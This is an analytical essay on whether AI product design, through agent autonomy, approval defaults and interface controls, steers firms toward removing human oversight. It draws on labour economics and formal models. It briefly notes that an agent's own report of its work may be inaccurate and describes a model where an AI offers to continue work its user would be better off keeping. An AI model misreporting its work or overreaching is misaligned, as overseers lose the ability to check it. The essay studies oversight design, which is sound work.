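# Do AI Developers' Product Design Choices Steer Deployment Toward Replacing Human Oversight?

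## What it means for a product to replace human oversight

AI developers sell their models inside products, and two products built on the same model can leave very different amounts of work to the user. A *copilot-style tool* suggests or drafts while a person decides each step. For example, a coding tool proposes the next line, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. An *agent* is an AI system with tools, such as a web browser or a connection to a company's database, that takes many actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. The boundary between the two is loose. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what counts as an agent, and it uses the term for systems that can plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence.

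*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as whatever lets people watch an automated system, check it, step in or overrule it. A product can weaken oversight by leading a firm to employ fewer of the people who used to do the work, or by removing the moments at which anyone could have caught a mistake. Either can happen without the other.

### Automation, augmentation and substitution

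*Automation* means that the AI does a task a person would otherwise do, while *augmentation* means that it helps a person who still does or directs the task. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, took these terms from labour economics and applied them to conversations with Claude, the AI model of their employer, Anthropic. They counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth, or only pasted error messages back until the code ran. They counted it as augmentation if the user refined a draft with Claude over several turns, asked for an explanation, or asked Claude to check the user's own work.

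*Substitution* means that a firm employs fewer people for some work because AI now does it. Economists often define automation as technology that substitutes for labour, so the two terms are easily confused. But a clerk who uses an AI model for all her letters and spends the time saved on the telephone has automated a task and kept her job. Conversation logs don't record employment, so they can't show substitution. Handa and colleagues add that people may rework an answer after they leave the chat window, so some of what looks like automation in the logs may be augmentation.

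Products bought for the same goal can affect workers differently. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine an airline that wants cheaper and more reliable aircraft maintenance. One tool it might buy uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide even an uncertified worker through the repair. Another uses a trained technician's photographs, diagnostic data and field notes to recommend which tests to run. A person does the repair in both cases, but the trained technician can often tell when a recommendation makes no sense. Someone who only follows directions mostly cannot, so they aren't much of a check on the work even if they are present throughout.

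### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy, the extent to which an agent works without its user, as something the developer chooses. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. An *operator* plans the research and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries, which is the role the copilot metaphor describes. A *collaborator* edits a shared plan and can take over any part of the work. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plan and gives direction as the agent works. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs approval for something consequential. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

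A model's capability limits how much human oversight its developer can remove. A weak model left unattended will fail at anything beyond narrow tasks, but a developer can make even a strong model ask before every step. Developers are therefore mostly free to require more human involvement than the model needs, and they use or give up that freedom when they decide whether to sell an assistant or an agent.

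### Four kinds of human checkpoint

A *human checkpoint* is a point in a process where a person can see, judge, change or stop what is happening. A process run by an agent can include four kinds of checkpoint, and each kind fails in a different way.

Approval comes before an action. The product shows an *approval prompt*, a request for permission, and waits. IMDA advises firms to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. Some products also offer *auto-approve*, a setting that lets actions proceed without a prompt, so whether a person approves each action often depends on the *default*, the setting a product has until someone changes it. Defaults can change quickly. In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users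 to approve each action unless they had changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that most plans would switch to a mode in which an automated check, rather than a person, reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones.

Interruption is when a person watching the agent work sees something going wrong and steps in without being asked. To do this, the person needs a view of the work, time to look at it and a control that does more than switch everything off. In Anthropic's records, experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through without approval and also interrupted more often, which suggests that interruption can partly replace approval as a checkpoint.

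Review happens after the agent has acted, either case by case, in batches or as an audit of a sample. How much it can repair depends on whether the action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that this depends on the action itself, while the product's design determines whether a human must approve it. An insurer can reopen a claim it wrongly refused, but it may never recover money it paid to a fraudster. Reviewers also need a reliable account of what the agent did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users must currently either rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the trace of its actions themselves.

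The agent itself can also call a stop. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints that designers write into a system's specification from requests that an agent makes while running, when it is uncertain or an instruction is unclear. In the proposed design, these requests go first to an orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, which decides whether to pass them on to a human. Because these stops occur only when the agent detects uncertainty, they don't catch mistakes it makes with confidence.

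*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends matching the check to the action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. Fewer approval prompts can mean worse oversight, or only that the prompts are better placed.

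### A desk that handles 1,000 claims a week

Take an imaginary insurer whose claims desk handles 1,000 claims a week. Ten clerks work there, and each decides 100.

With a copilot-style tool, the software reads the file, finds the policy clause and drafts a decision, and a clerk decides each of the 1,000 claims a week. With an agent, the software reads the file, pays or refuses the claim, and writes to the claimant. Clerks see only the 50 claims a week that the agent cannot settle. If each of these takes four times as long as an ordinary claim, they are enough work for two clerks, compared with ten under the copilot-style tool.

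The insurer has also lost 950 checkpoints a week that no process chart listed. A worker who does a task also serves as a check on it. While deciding claims, the clerk could notice that the same garage had billed three customers for the same door, or that a new rule was shutting out people the policy covered, and she could hold the payment or tell her manager. The insurer got this checking as part of paying her to decide claims, so it had no separate budget line for anyone to defend when an agent took over the decisions.

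Suppose the software gets 30 of the 1,000 claims wrong, and 10 of those are among the 50 it refers. A clerk has a chance to catch all 30 errors with the copilot-style tool but only 10 with the agent, so 20 wrong decisions go out unreviewed every week. Those 20 are probably harder to find, since nothing about them led the agent to refer them.

Suppose the insurer then cuts the desk from ten clerks to three. Two take the referrals. The third draws 95 of the 950 settled claims at random each week, decides them again without seeing the agent's answers, and has the power to reopen claims or halt the agent. If she judges them all correctly, she will find about two of the 20 unseen errors each week. This directly helps few claimants, but over two months it turns up about 16 errors, which may well be enough to reveal that the agent keeps misreading one exclusion clause.

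Suppose a rival insurer keeps all ten clerks and has them sign off every decision the software proposes, with the answer already filled in and a target for claims per hour. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. If this happens to the clerks, the insurer will record 1,000 human approvals a week even though nobody has read the files. It will have almost no check left despite keeping all its staff, whereas its competitor still has a working check after cutting seven clerks. Neither headcount nor the number of approvals is a good measure of oversight. IMDA tells firms to audit the human oversight itself, for example by monitoring how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond.

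### The claim as a chain

The claim that product design steers firms toward replacing human oversight has three links:

1. The developer's design changes how much users delegate, that is, how much of a task, and of the decisions in it, they hand to the AI.
2. More delegation changes whom the firm employs.
3. Delegation and staffing together change which checkpoints survive.

A product's design permits delegation without compelling it. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a product as an upper limit on autonomy. The provider sets the limit, and the user and the AI settle how much delegation takes place within it. One of the paper's examples is a hospital system for reviewing claims that offers templates, logs and permission settings but still requires human approval. Anthropic, drawing on its own usage records, similarly describes the autonomy that agents exercise in practice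 as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

Delegation need not reduce staff either. The insurer could keep its ten clerks and take on five times the claims. Handing a task over can also create work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared human workflows and found that AI sped people up by 24.3% when they used it for augmentation but slowed them down by 17.7% when they used it for automation, because they spent time reviewing and debugging its output. Agents that make fewer mistakes than those of 2025 would leave less to fix. A firm that loses some checkpoints can also build others, as the insurer with the auditor did.

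### Three rival explanations

If an insurer moves from a copilot-style tool to an agent and then halves its desk staff, the product's design may have had little to do with the cut.

One reason people delegate more may be that the models have improved. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that the share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. They suggested that better models or growing user confidence could explain the rise, and noted that the user base had also changed. Common ways of measuring agents make capability hard to separate from design. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of an agent's autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well it performs but provide little information about how often it involves its user.

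Buyer demand can also shape a product's design. The insurer may have wanted fewer people on the desk before it spoke to any vendor, and looked for a product that would allow that. Caro-Burnett points out that large customers may negotiate permissions, monitoring and limits on autonomy. When they do, the design partly reflects what they asked for. Developers may still have their own reasons to build products that replace oversight. The theory of directed technical change is relevant here because it holds that profit incentives determine which kinds of technology get developed.

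Another problem is *selection*, meaning that people who choose different products may already differ in what they want to do. In Caro-Burnett's model, users who gain more from delegation buy products with higher ceilings. Agent users would then delegate more than chat users even if no product changed anyone's habits. Separate research by Anthropic found that Claude does more work per instruction when the user brings more expertise to a session, so a product that attracts experts could show heavy delegation for that reason alone.

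Researchers can attribute an effect to the design only if they hold all three factors constant. A clean test would give the same model to comparable claims desks, randomly assign each desk the copilot-style version or the agent, and a year later count the claims delegated, the clerks employed and the errors caught.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most evidence falls short of that test and covers only part of the chain. Logs of real interactions with a product are the most direct evidence of delegation. But Anthropic warns that an agent that appears to act alone in the company's logs may have its work reviewed later by a person in the customer's own systems. Such logs would not show the auditor at the claims desk.

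| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Economic theory | Why developers and firms might profit from replacing workers | Whether they have done so |
| Formal models | How autonomy, oversight tools and price fit together under stated assumptions | Whether real users and providers meet the assumptions |
| Historical cases | How earlier machines changed jobs and checks, sometimes over decades | Whether AI products will follow the same course |
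| Inspection of products | Which checkpoints a product offers, and which are on by default | Whether anyone uses them with care |
| Usage records | How much people delegate, approve and interrupt | What happens outside the product, including to jobs |
| Experiments on oversight | Whether a design causes people to catch more or fewer errors | Whether the effect lasts for years inside a firm |
| Interviews, surveys and job data | What firms report doing, and how employment moved | How much of the change came from the product's design |

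## Economic theory: why developers may build for replacement

An AI developer can assign its engineers to build an agent or a copilot-style tool. The theory of directed technical change treats that choice as an investment whose return depends on wages, prices and the number of likely buyers. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, developed the modern form of the theory to explain wage inequality, long before companies sold AI agents.

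### Which inventions pay

The share of college graduates in the US labour force rose quickly in the 1970s. Their pay relative to other workers fell at first, as expected when supply grows, but rose again in the 1980s. Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, suggested that the extra graduates had enlarged the market for technology that graduates use, which led inventors to develop more of it. In this account, the new technology made graduates more productive and increased their pay advantage, possibly above its original level.

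Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, gave the incentive a general form. Suppose an inventor can design machines for skilled workers or for unskilled workers. The profit from the first kind, relative to the second, is:

```
V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)
```

Here V is the value of owning a new machine design, p is the price of the goods each group makes, H and L are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and β, between 0 and 1, is labour's share in making those goods. The term with the prices is the *price effect*. A machine is worth more if it helps make something expensive, which favours inventions for scarce workers. The last term is the *market-size effect*. A machine that more people can use sells more copies, which favours inventions for plentiful workers.

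The two effects work in opposite directions, because a group that grows also makes its own goods cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap one group for the other when relative wages change. Once prices have adjusted, and with existing technology held fixed, the relative profit from skilled workers' machines is proportional to (H/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where H/L is the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers. Doubling that ratio raises the relative profit by about 41% if σ is 2 and halves it if σ is 0.5.

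This formula describes tools that people use. The market for an agent that replaces a clerk is instead the money firms now spend on the clerk's work. Suppose each of the ten clerks at the imaginary claims desk costs the insurer $60,000 a year. A copilot-style tool that raises a clerk's output from 100 claims a week to 125 lets eight people do the work of ten, so the insurer would pay up to $120,000 a year for it. An agent that leaves work for only two clerks could sell for up to $480,000 a year. If both cost the same to build and run, the developer would rather sell the agent.

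That comparison counts only wages. At 1,000 claims a week and an average payout of $2,000, the desk pays out about $100 million a year. A tool that helped clerks avoid wrong payments worth 1% of that would save $1 million, more than the desk's payroll. The profit motive therefore favours replacement most where wages cost a lot and mistakes cost little, or where someone other than the buyer pays for the mistakes.

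### What happens to labour when a machine takes a task

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a range of tasks that either people or capital (machines and software) can perform. The tasks run from N − 1 to N, and people's advantage over capital increases along the range. Capital performs every task up to a threshold, I, and people perform the rest. Automation raises I, and inventing new tasks that suit people raises N.

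The wage bill, the total employers pay for labour, equals value added multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation takes tasks away from people, which always lowers labour's share (the *displacement effect*). It also makes production cheaper, which raises both value added and the demand for people in the remaining tasks (the *productivity effect*).

In the simplest version of the model, where σ is 1, labour's share is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.4 in an industry with value added of $100 million, labour gets 60%, or $60 million. If firms then automate another tenth of the tasks, labour's share falls to 50%. Even if value added rises to $105 million, the wage bill drops to $52.5 million. Value added would have to exceed $120 million for workers as a group to earn more than before. New tasks raise labour's share again, so if N then rises to 1.1, the share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo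 call this the *reinstatement effect*.

Automation that barely saves money can be worse for workers than automation that saves a great deal. The productivity gain depends on how much cheaper the machine is than a person, but the displacement is just as large either way. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) add the self-checkout till, which shifts scanning from cashiers to customers without making groceries much cheaper. Output per cashier rises, but employers hire according to what one more cashier would add, and that may not rise at all.

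Agents have improved a great deal since those examples, and a very good agent might create more demand for labour than a mediocre one. But that would not preserve oversight. Whether the agent is slightly cheaper than the clerks or far cheaper, 950 claims a week are processed without a clerk looking at them.

The effect of automation also depends on where it happens. A machine saves more when wages are high and workers are scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is why industrial robots seem to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have ageing workforces, than in the United States. Workers can also find work in other industries. As reapers and harvesters spread across American farms between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. But activity moved into manufacturing, where labour's share was higher and rose from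 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, and total demand for labour grew.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, nearly offsetting the loss. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year while reinstatement fell to 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in each industry's labour share. After subtracting what changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, they counted a remaining fall as automation and a remaining rise as new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms in an industry gained the power to charge higher prices and kept the proceeds as profit, the resulting fall in labour share would be wrongly counted as automation.

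### Taxes and excessive automation

A firm may buy a machine that costs society more than the worker it replaces, which economists call *excessive automation*. Suppose a task costs $30 in wages plus $8 in labour taxes, and a machine can do it for $36. The worker costs the firm $38, so it buys the machine and saves $2. But the machine uses $36 of resources, while the worker's time is worth $30. The treasury loses $8, the firm gains $2, and the other $6 is wasted. A tax on the machine at the same rate would add $9.60 to its price, and the firm would keep the worker.

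The result depends on what the worker does next. The waste is $6 if she leaves paid work and values her free time at $30. If she wants a job but can't find one, and values the free time at only $20, the waste is $16. But if she moves to another employer who also pays $38 for her work, the treasury still collects its $8, and the economy has spent $36 to free $38 worth of labour, so the firm was right to buy the machine. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* makes this objection to the self-checkout example, which leaves out whatever useful work the cashiers go on to do.

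Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the effective US tax rate on labour is 25.5% to 33.5%. By their estimates, the rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax reforms of 2017, with more generous depreciation allowances explaining about half of the decline. In their model, the best rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital. Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to those rates would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%. The welfare gain would be much smaller, equal to 0.38% of consumption, because the machines that firms would give up were reducing their costs slightly.

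The think tank ITIF (2020) rejected both the comparison of tax rates and the remedy in a related MIT report, arguing that heavier taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. Even if the estimates are right, they apply only loosely to AI products. A firm that subscribes to an agent owns no equipment, so it benefits from the favourable tax treatment of machinery only through the vendor's price, although it saves the labour taxes directly. A copilot-style tool that lets eight clerks do the work of ten also saves labour taxes, but on two salaries, while the agent saves them on eight. The larger saving strengthens the developer's reason to prefer the agent, but the tax rules don't depend on whether anyone still reads the claims.

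### Why tools for workers may be scarce

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, whose aircraft-maintenance example appeared earlier, ask why the market doesn't supply more of what they call pro-worker AI, technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They count only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers, a test that many copilot-style tools would fail. An electric cable stripper, for example, makes an electrician faster, but it can lower her pay if the price of cabling falls by more than her output rises. A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin, lets a medical technician do what once required a blood draw and a laboratory, but it exposes the people who used to do that work to competition.

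They see misaligned incentives for both sellers and buyers. Managers in a firm with hostile labour relations may want machines so that they depend less on a union. Firms may also automate to capture pay that exceeds what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a business earns $100, of which specialised staff receive $40 and shareholders $60. If automation cuts the total to $90 but the staff's share to $15, shareholders receive $75, so they will favour the change even though it reduces the total.

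Developers build what such buyers want. Path dependence then sets in. A company that has learned to build and market automation software finds it easier to sell another automation product than something new, and start-ups that hope to sell to that company, or be bought by it, build automation products too. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that ideology also plays a part, because the AI field treats artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed people at all cognitive tasks, as its highest goal. They say this draws research money toward imitating workers.

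Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's account of the motives is more persuasive than their evidence that the market has failed. They acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. In the abstract of their working paper, they write that market failures "may lead to" underinvestment, but in the Brookings version they write that the failures do lead to it. A simpler explanation is that tools for workers are sometimes less profitable because they are less useful. They doubt this, partly because they think AI is too unreliable to act alone in most expert work, whereas AI that assists an expert doesn't have to be infallible. That reason weakens as agents become more reliable.

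Their examples do show that developers can build the alternative. Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant drafts maintenance recommendations that an engineer then corrects, and it reportedly halved the time engineers spend on reports. The US patent office gave its examiners a search tool that finds documents similar to one they have already judged relevant, and by June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used at least one AI search feature. On a Chinese delivery platform, a chatbot that converts speech to text and back raised hearing-impaired couriers' customer ratings until they matched, and then exceeded, those of other couriers. An expert still judges the output in the first two cases. The chatbot gives people better access to a job that had partly excluded them because it required phone calls, so it isn't an example of human oversight.

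Another example, Empowerment Companion, is harder to classify. It advises cleaners on products and techniques, and uses computer vision to confirm that they have met the terms of the contract. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare it with Flex, the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two products use much the same technology and differ in intention, but say they cannot predict whether employers will use Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. Both products check workers' performance, so a tool meant to support workers can still give them no way to check the software.

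### Nine policies, seen from the designer's desk

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose nine policy directions intended to raise the value of workers' skills. Whether any of them would also change what a product lets a person see, judge or stop is a separate question.

| Policy direction | How it could reach a product designer | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Steer AI in health care and education | Public payers can write a clinician's or teacher's approval into contracts | Direct |
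| Build AI expertise in government | Public buyers gain staff who can judge a product | Indirect, but the first policy needs it |
| Fund research on AI that works with people | Designers can adopt the findings or ignore them | Weak |
| Run prize competitions | Organisers can make human control a condition of winning | Direct, for entrants |
| Even out taxes on labour and software | Buyers have less reason to want replacement | Indirect, and blind to checkpoints |
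| Enforce competition law | Rivals get room to sell something different | Indirect; rivals may build agents too |
| Give workers a voice | Safety rules can bar untested products from risky uses | Direct if the rules bind, otherwise it stops at the employer |
| Protect workers' expertise from copying | Developers pay more for examples of expert work | Direct on cost, but assistants need those examples too |
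| Loosen occupational licensing | More people may lawfully do skilled work with a tool's help | Indirect, and it may remove a qualified checker |

Public purchasing gives governments the most influence over design. Government insurance programmes paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92% of spending on schools. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, and within a decade the share of hospitals that had them rose from roughly 10% to nearly 100%. A similar programme could refuse to pay for any agent that denies treatment before a clinician has seen the file. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson don't propose that rule, but it would constrain designers in a way that a payroll tax change would not.

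The measures in the last two rows of the table could backfire. Schneider Electric trained its assistant on reports written by engineers, so a law that makes such material expensive would raise the cost of both helpful tools and agents. Licensing rules prevent less qualified people from doing work they could do with a good tool, so relaxing the rules would enlarge the market for such tools. But the rules are also one of the few legal reasons a firm has to keep someone on the job who can recognise a mistake.

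In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to the whole list. He argues that economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and that most of the nine policies have no clear link to any such failure. He also finds the definition odd, because education spreads scarce skills and so reduces what the people who already have them can charge, yet nobody calls schools anti-worker. His first complaint is a little too strong, since the tax proposal does address a specific distortion. For oversight, the obvious unpriced harm is what an unchecked decision does to people outside the firm, but the paper's list of market failures doesn't include it.

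### The Turing Trap and the reply to it

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) makes a related argument about bargaining power. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks this goal has encouraged researchers to build machines that imitate people rather than extend what people can do. A worker has little bargaining power if a machine can imitate her, but she can still insist on a share of the value if the machine helps her do something it couldn't do without her. Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, business executives and policymakers all currently have excessive incentives to automate. The trap is that workers who lose economic power also lose the political influence they would need to change those incentives.

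Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that a developer who tries to automate a human task often ends up augmenting people in their other tasks, or in whole jobs. As they write in an article for the Rotman School of Management, "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." In their view, the effect on inequality depends mainly on whose tasks the machine takes over. If software takes over a rare and well-paid skill, people who lacked that skill gain, but if it assists only the few who have the skill, it may increase inequality.

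Ride-hailing, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson discuss themselves, illustrates this reply. The apps removed the need to know a city's streets. Between 2000 and 2018 many more Americans became taxi drivers and chauffeurs, while average earnings in the occupation fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. The same software made experienced drivers' knowledge less valuable and gave newcomers work, and nobody could have predicted both effects from the developer's intentions.

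The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In a column for VoxEU, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had already observed that AI assistants for programmers, writers and customer-service staff both automate and augment work. The software writes the first draft, and a person applies judgement before anything goes out. A developer who lets the software send its own draft removes that human checkpoint by changing one step of the product, and may have the same aim of saving the user time.

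The reply from Agrawal and his co-authors therefore weakens any inference from what a designer wants to what workers earn. It is less helpful for determining who can catch errors. A new driver who depends on the app may miss a bad route, just as the uncertified aircraft worker who follows a hard hat's directions may miss a mistake in them. Software that spreads a skill can thus be good for equality and still weaken oversight.

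### Adding supervision to the theory

None of these models includes a step where a person checks the work. In the task model, each task is done either by people or by capital, and nobody has to inspect what capital produces. The theory can explain why a developer would find it profitable to replace an insurer's clerk, but not whether the insurer would then hire an auditor.

Even under a neutral tax code, a firm may leave out human oversight if its customers bear most of the losses from mistakes. Suppose there are no taxes and a worker does a task for $30 without error. A machine does it for $25, but its mistakes cause an average of $5 of damage per task, of which the firm bears $1 and its customers bear $4. A human check that catches every mistake costs $3. The firm's cost is $30 with the worker, $28 with the machine and the check, and $26 with the machine alone, so it chooses the unchecked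 machine. Once customers' losses are included, the unchecked machine costs $30 and the checked one still costs $28. The efficient choice is therefore to replace the worker but keep the check, which the firm would do if it had to pay for its customers' losses.

If the firm adds the check, it creates a task for a person, which in Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms reinstates some of the labour that the machine displaced. Whether that person gets good tools again depends on where developers direct their invention. A claims desk with one auditor is a tenth of the market that ten clerks were, so developers have less reason to improve her tools. But her judgement protects far more claims than any one clerk's did, so the insurer may pay more for each licence. The market-size and price effects work in opposite directions here, as they do for skilled and unskilled workers. Finding out which is stronger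 requires a model that includes supervision in the provider's decision about how much autonomy to sell.

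## Formal models: how a provider chooses autonomy and oversight tools

In Caro-Burnett's model, the provider chooses the product's price, its autonomy ceiling and its *interface richness*, I. The autonomy ceiling is the largest share of a task that the AI may carry out. Interface richness covers everything a user has for instructing and watching the AI, including structured forms, stored context, activity logs and approval controls. A provider could sell a lot of autonomy with few of these tools, or very little autonomy with many, and Caro-Burnett works out which combinations would be most profitable.

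### When the AI offers and when the user should accept

A user who does a task herself gets a payoff of 1. She would get x, which is always above 1, if the AI did the whole task without error. This x is her *readiness* to delegate, and it is higher if she can specify the task well or has better uses for her time. The expected loss from the AI's errors when it does the whole task is 1/(κθI), where κ is the general precision of the provider's technology and θ is the AI's reliability on this task. Only the AI can observe θ, and it either stops or offers to continue. If it offers to continue, the user chooses how much of the task to hand over, up to the ceiling.

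The model gives the AI a payoff of its own, equal to the value of the work it does, or zero if it stops. It therefore offers to continue whenever that value is not negative:

```
x − 1/(κθI) ≥ 0,   which means   θ ≥ 1/(κIx)
```

The user gives up a payoff of 1 when she hands over the task. If she could see θ, she would delegate only when:

```
x − 1/(κθI) ≥ 1,   which means   θ ≥ 1/(κI(x − 1))
```

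The user's cutoff is higher because x − 1 is smaller than x. The *disagreement region* lies between the two cutoffs, where the AI offers to do work that the user would be better off keeping. The disagreement arises without deception, because the AI's payoff leaves out what she could have achieved herself.

Since she can't tell which offers fall in that region, she has to judge them by their average. Her payoff changes linearly with the share she delegates, so she delegates either nothing or as much as the product allows.

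Suppose x is 2, κ is 1, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.1. With a basic interface, I = 1, the AI offers to continue when θ is at least 0.5, and the user's gain from full delegation, averaged over all cases, is:

```
∫ (1 − 1/θ) dθ  from 0.5 to 1.1  =  0.6 − ln 2.2  ≈  −0.19
```

She keeps control. If the provider doubles the richness of the interface, the gain becomes 0.85 − 0.5 × ln 4.4, or about +0.11, and she delegates up to the ceiling. She switches to delegating when I is about 1.6.

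| | I = 1 | I = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest θ at which the AI offers to continue | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Lowest θ at which the user would agree if she could see it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cases in which the AI offers | 60% | 85% |
| Cases in the disagreement region | 50% | 25% |
| User's average gain from full delegation | −0.19 | +0.11 |
| Share of the task she hands over after an offer | None | Up to the ceiling |

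Better oversight tools can therefore increase delegation. In this example, they also halve the disagreement region, but the user now hands over the work that falls in it, although she handed over nothing with the basic interface. If she could see θ and refuse those cases, her average gain would be 0.21 instead of 0.11. Caro-Burnett suggests that a provider could get the same result by changing how it evaluates the AI, for example by giving a hospital's claims-review system credit for referring a claim that a person would handle better. In the numerical example, the AI would then offer to continue in 60% of cases instead of 85%, and the user would be better off.

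This result covers only a rather narrow kind of "oversight". A richer interface helps only by making the AI's work more accurate, as when a structured template reduces mistakes in reading a bill. Nobody in the model catches an error after the AI makes it. κ and I affect delegation only through their product, so an AI twice as precise, sold with the basic interface, would also produce a gain of 0.11. A researcher therefore could not tell from the rise in delegation alone whether better design or a more capable AI caused it.

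### Why a provider might hold autonomy back

Caro-Burnett's main result is that the most profitable product line gives users with higher readiness more autonomy and a richer interface, or at least no less of either. Users who delegate more work gain more from accuracy, so they will pay more for tools that improve it. Users with low readiness may get no delegation. Among users who delegate, each readiness level gets a different product, except that the highest levels may share one that permits full autonomy.

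Because the provider can't tell which customers are ready to delegate, it can earn more by restricting its cheaper products. Suppose full autonomy is worth $20 a month to an occasional user and $100 to a heavy user, and partial autonomy is worth proportionally less. If the provider sells a half-autonomy plan for $10, the heavy user could buy it and come out $40 ahead, so she will pay at most $60 for the full plan. If the cheaper plan allows only a tenth of the autonomy and costs $2, she will pay up to $92. With one customer of each kind, this raises revenue from $70 to $94, so the provider has a reason unrelated to safety to withhold autonomy that is feasible and legal.

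In this model, the provider has no profit motive to move every customer to an agent. Design still matters because customers who delegate at all delegate up to the ceiling, so a higher ceiling means more delegation. But the selection problem remains, since the customers who most wanted to delegate get the highest ceilings.

The proof relies on assumptions about the market. One sufficient condition is that users with high readiness are at least as common as users with low readiness, which seems doubtful for a new technology. The same ordering holds without that condition once the AI is precise enough. Greater precision also leads the provider to offer more autonomy and can attract less-ready users, as long as the best product changes smoothly. The interface may become richer or poorer, so a provider with a better model might raise the autonomy ceiling while cutting back the tools for supervision.

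### Scores for 35 AI products

To see whether real products follow this pattern, Caro-Burnett collected documentation for 35 AI configurations on 7 and 8 May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored each from 0 to 1 on eight features of autonomy, such as planning and working in the background, and eight features of the interface. Averaging each set of eight gave every configuration one score for autonomy and one for interface richness. ChatGPT's ordinary chat scored 0.33 for autonomy and 0.29 for interface richness, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored 0.91 and 0.84. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 across all 35 configurations and 0.90 among the 14 general commercial products.

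Most of the higher correlation comes from the gap between plain chatbots and the other products. Removing the four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) from the published scores lowers the correlation among the remaining ten products to about 0.46. Removing Microsoft 365 Copilot as well brings it close to zero. The data thus support a difference between chatbots and more elaborate products, but give little evidence that autonomy and interface richness rise together among the more elaborate ones.

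Caro-Burnett chose the examples by hand to illustrate variety, so they don't represent the market, and some are generic categories such as "procurement copilots". Some product features count toward both scores, which raises the correlation by construction. The interface score is also an imperfect measure of oversight, because only three of its eight features (governance, observability and intervention) clearly concern watching or stopping the AI. The rest include context, reusability and collaboration, so a product could score well while offering few human checkpoints.

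The seven specialised products all score above 0.75 for interface richness, but their autonomy scores range from 0.41 to 0.82. Rich controls evidently don't require a highly autonomous agent. Caro-Burnett suggests that negotiated contracts, which the model does not include, could explain the spread in autonomy scores.

### Supervision takes working time

The user in Caro-Burnett's model spends no time supervising. In *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026), supervision time is the main thing a worker gives up to use AI. She has a fixed number of hours, so time spent instructing a tool and reviewing its output is time she can't spend on her own work. The tool's usefulness to her depends on how much it produces per hour of supervision.

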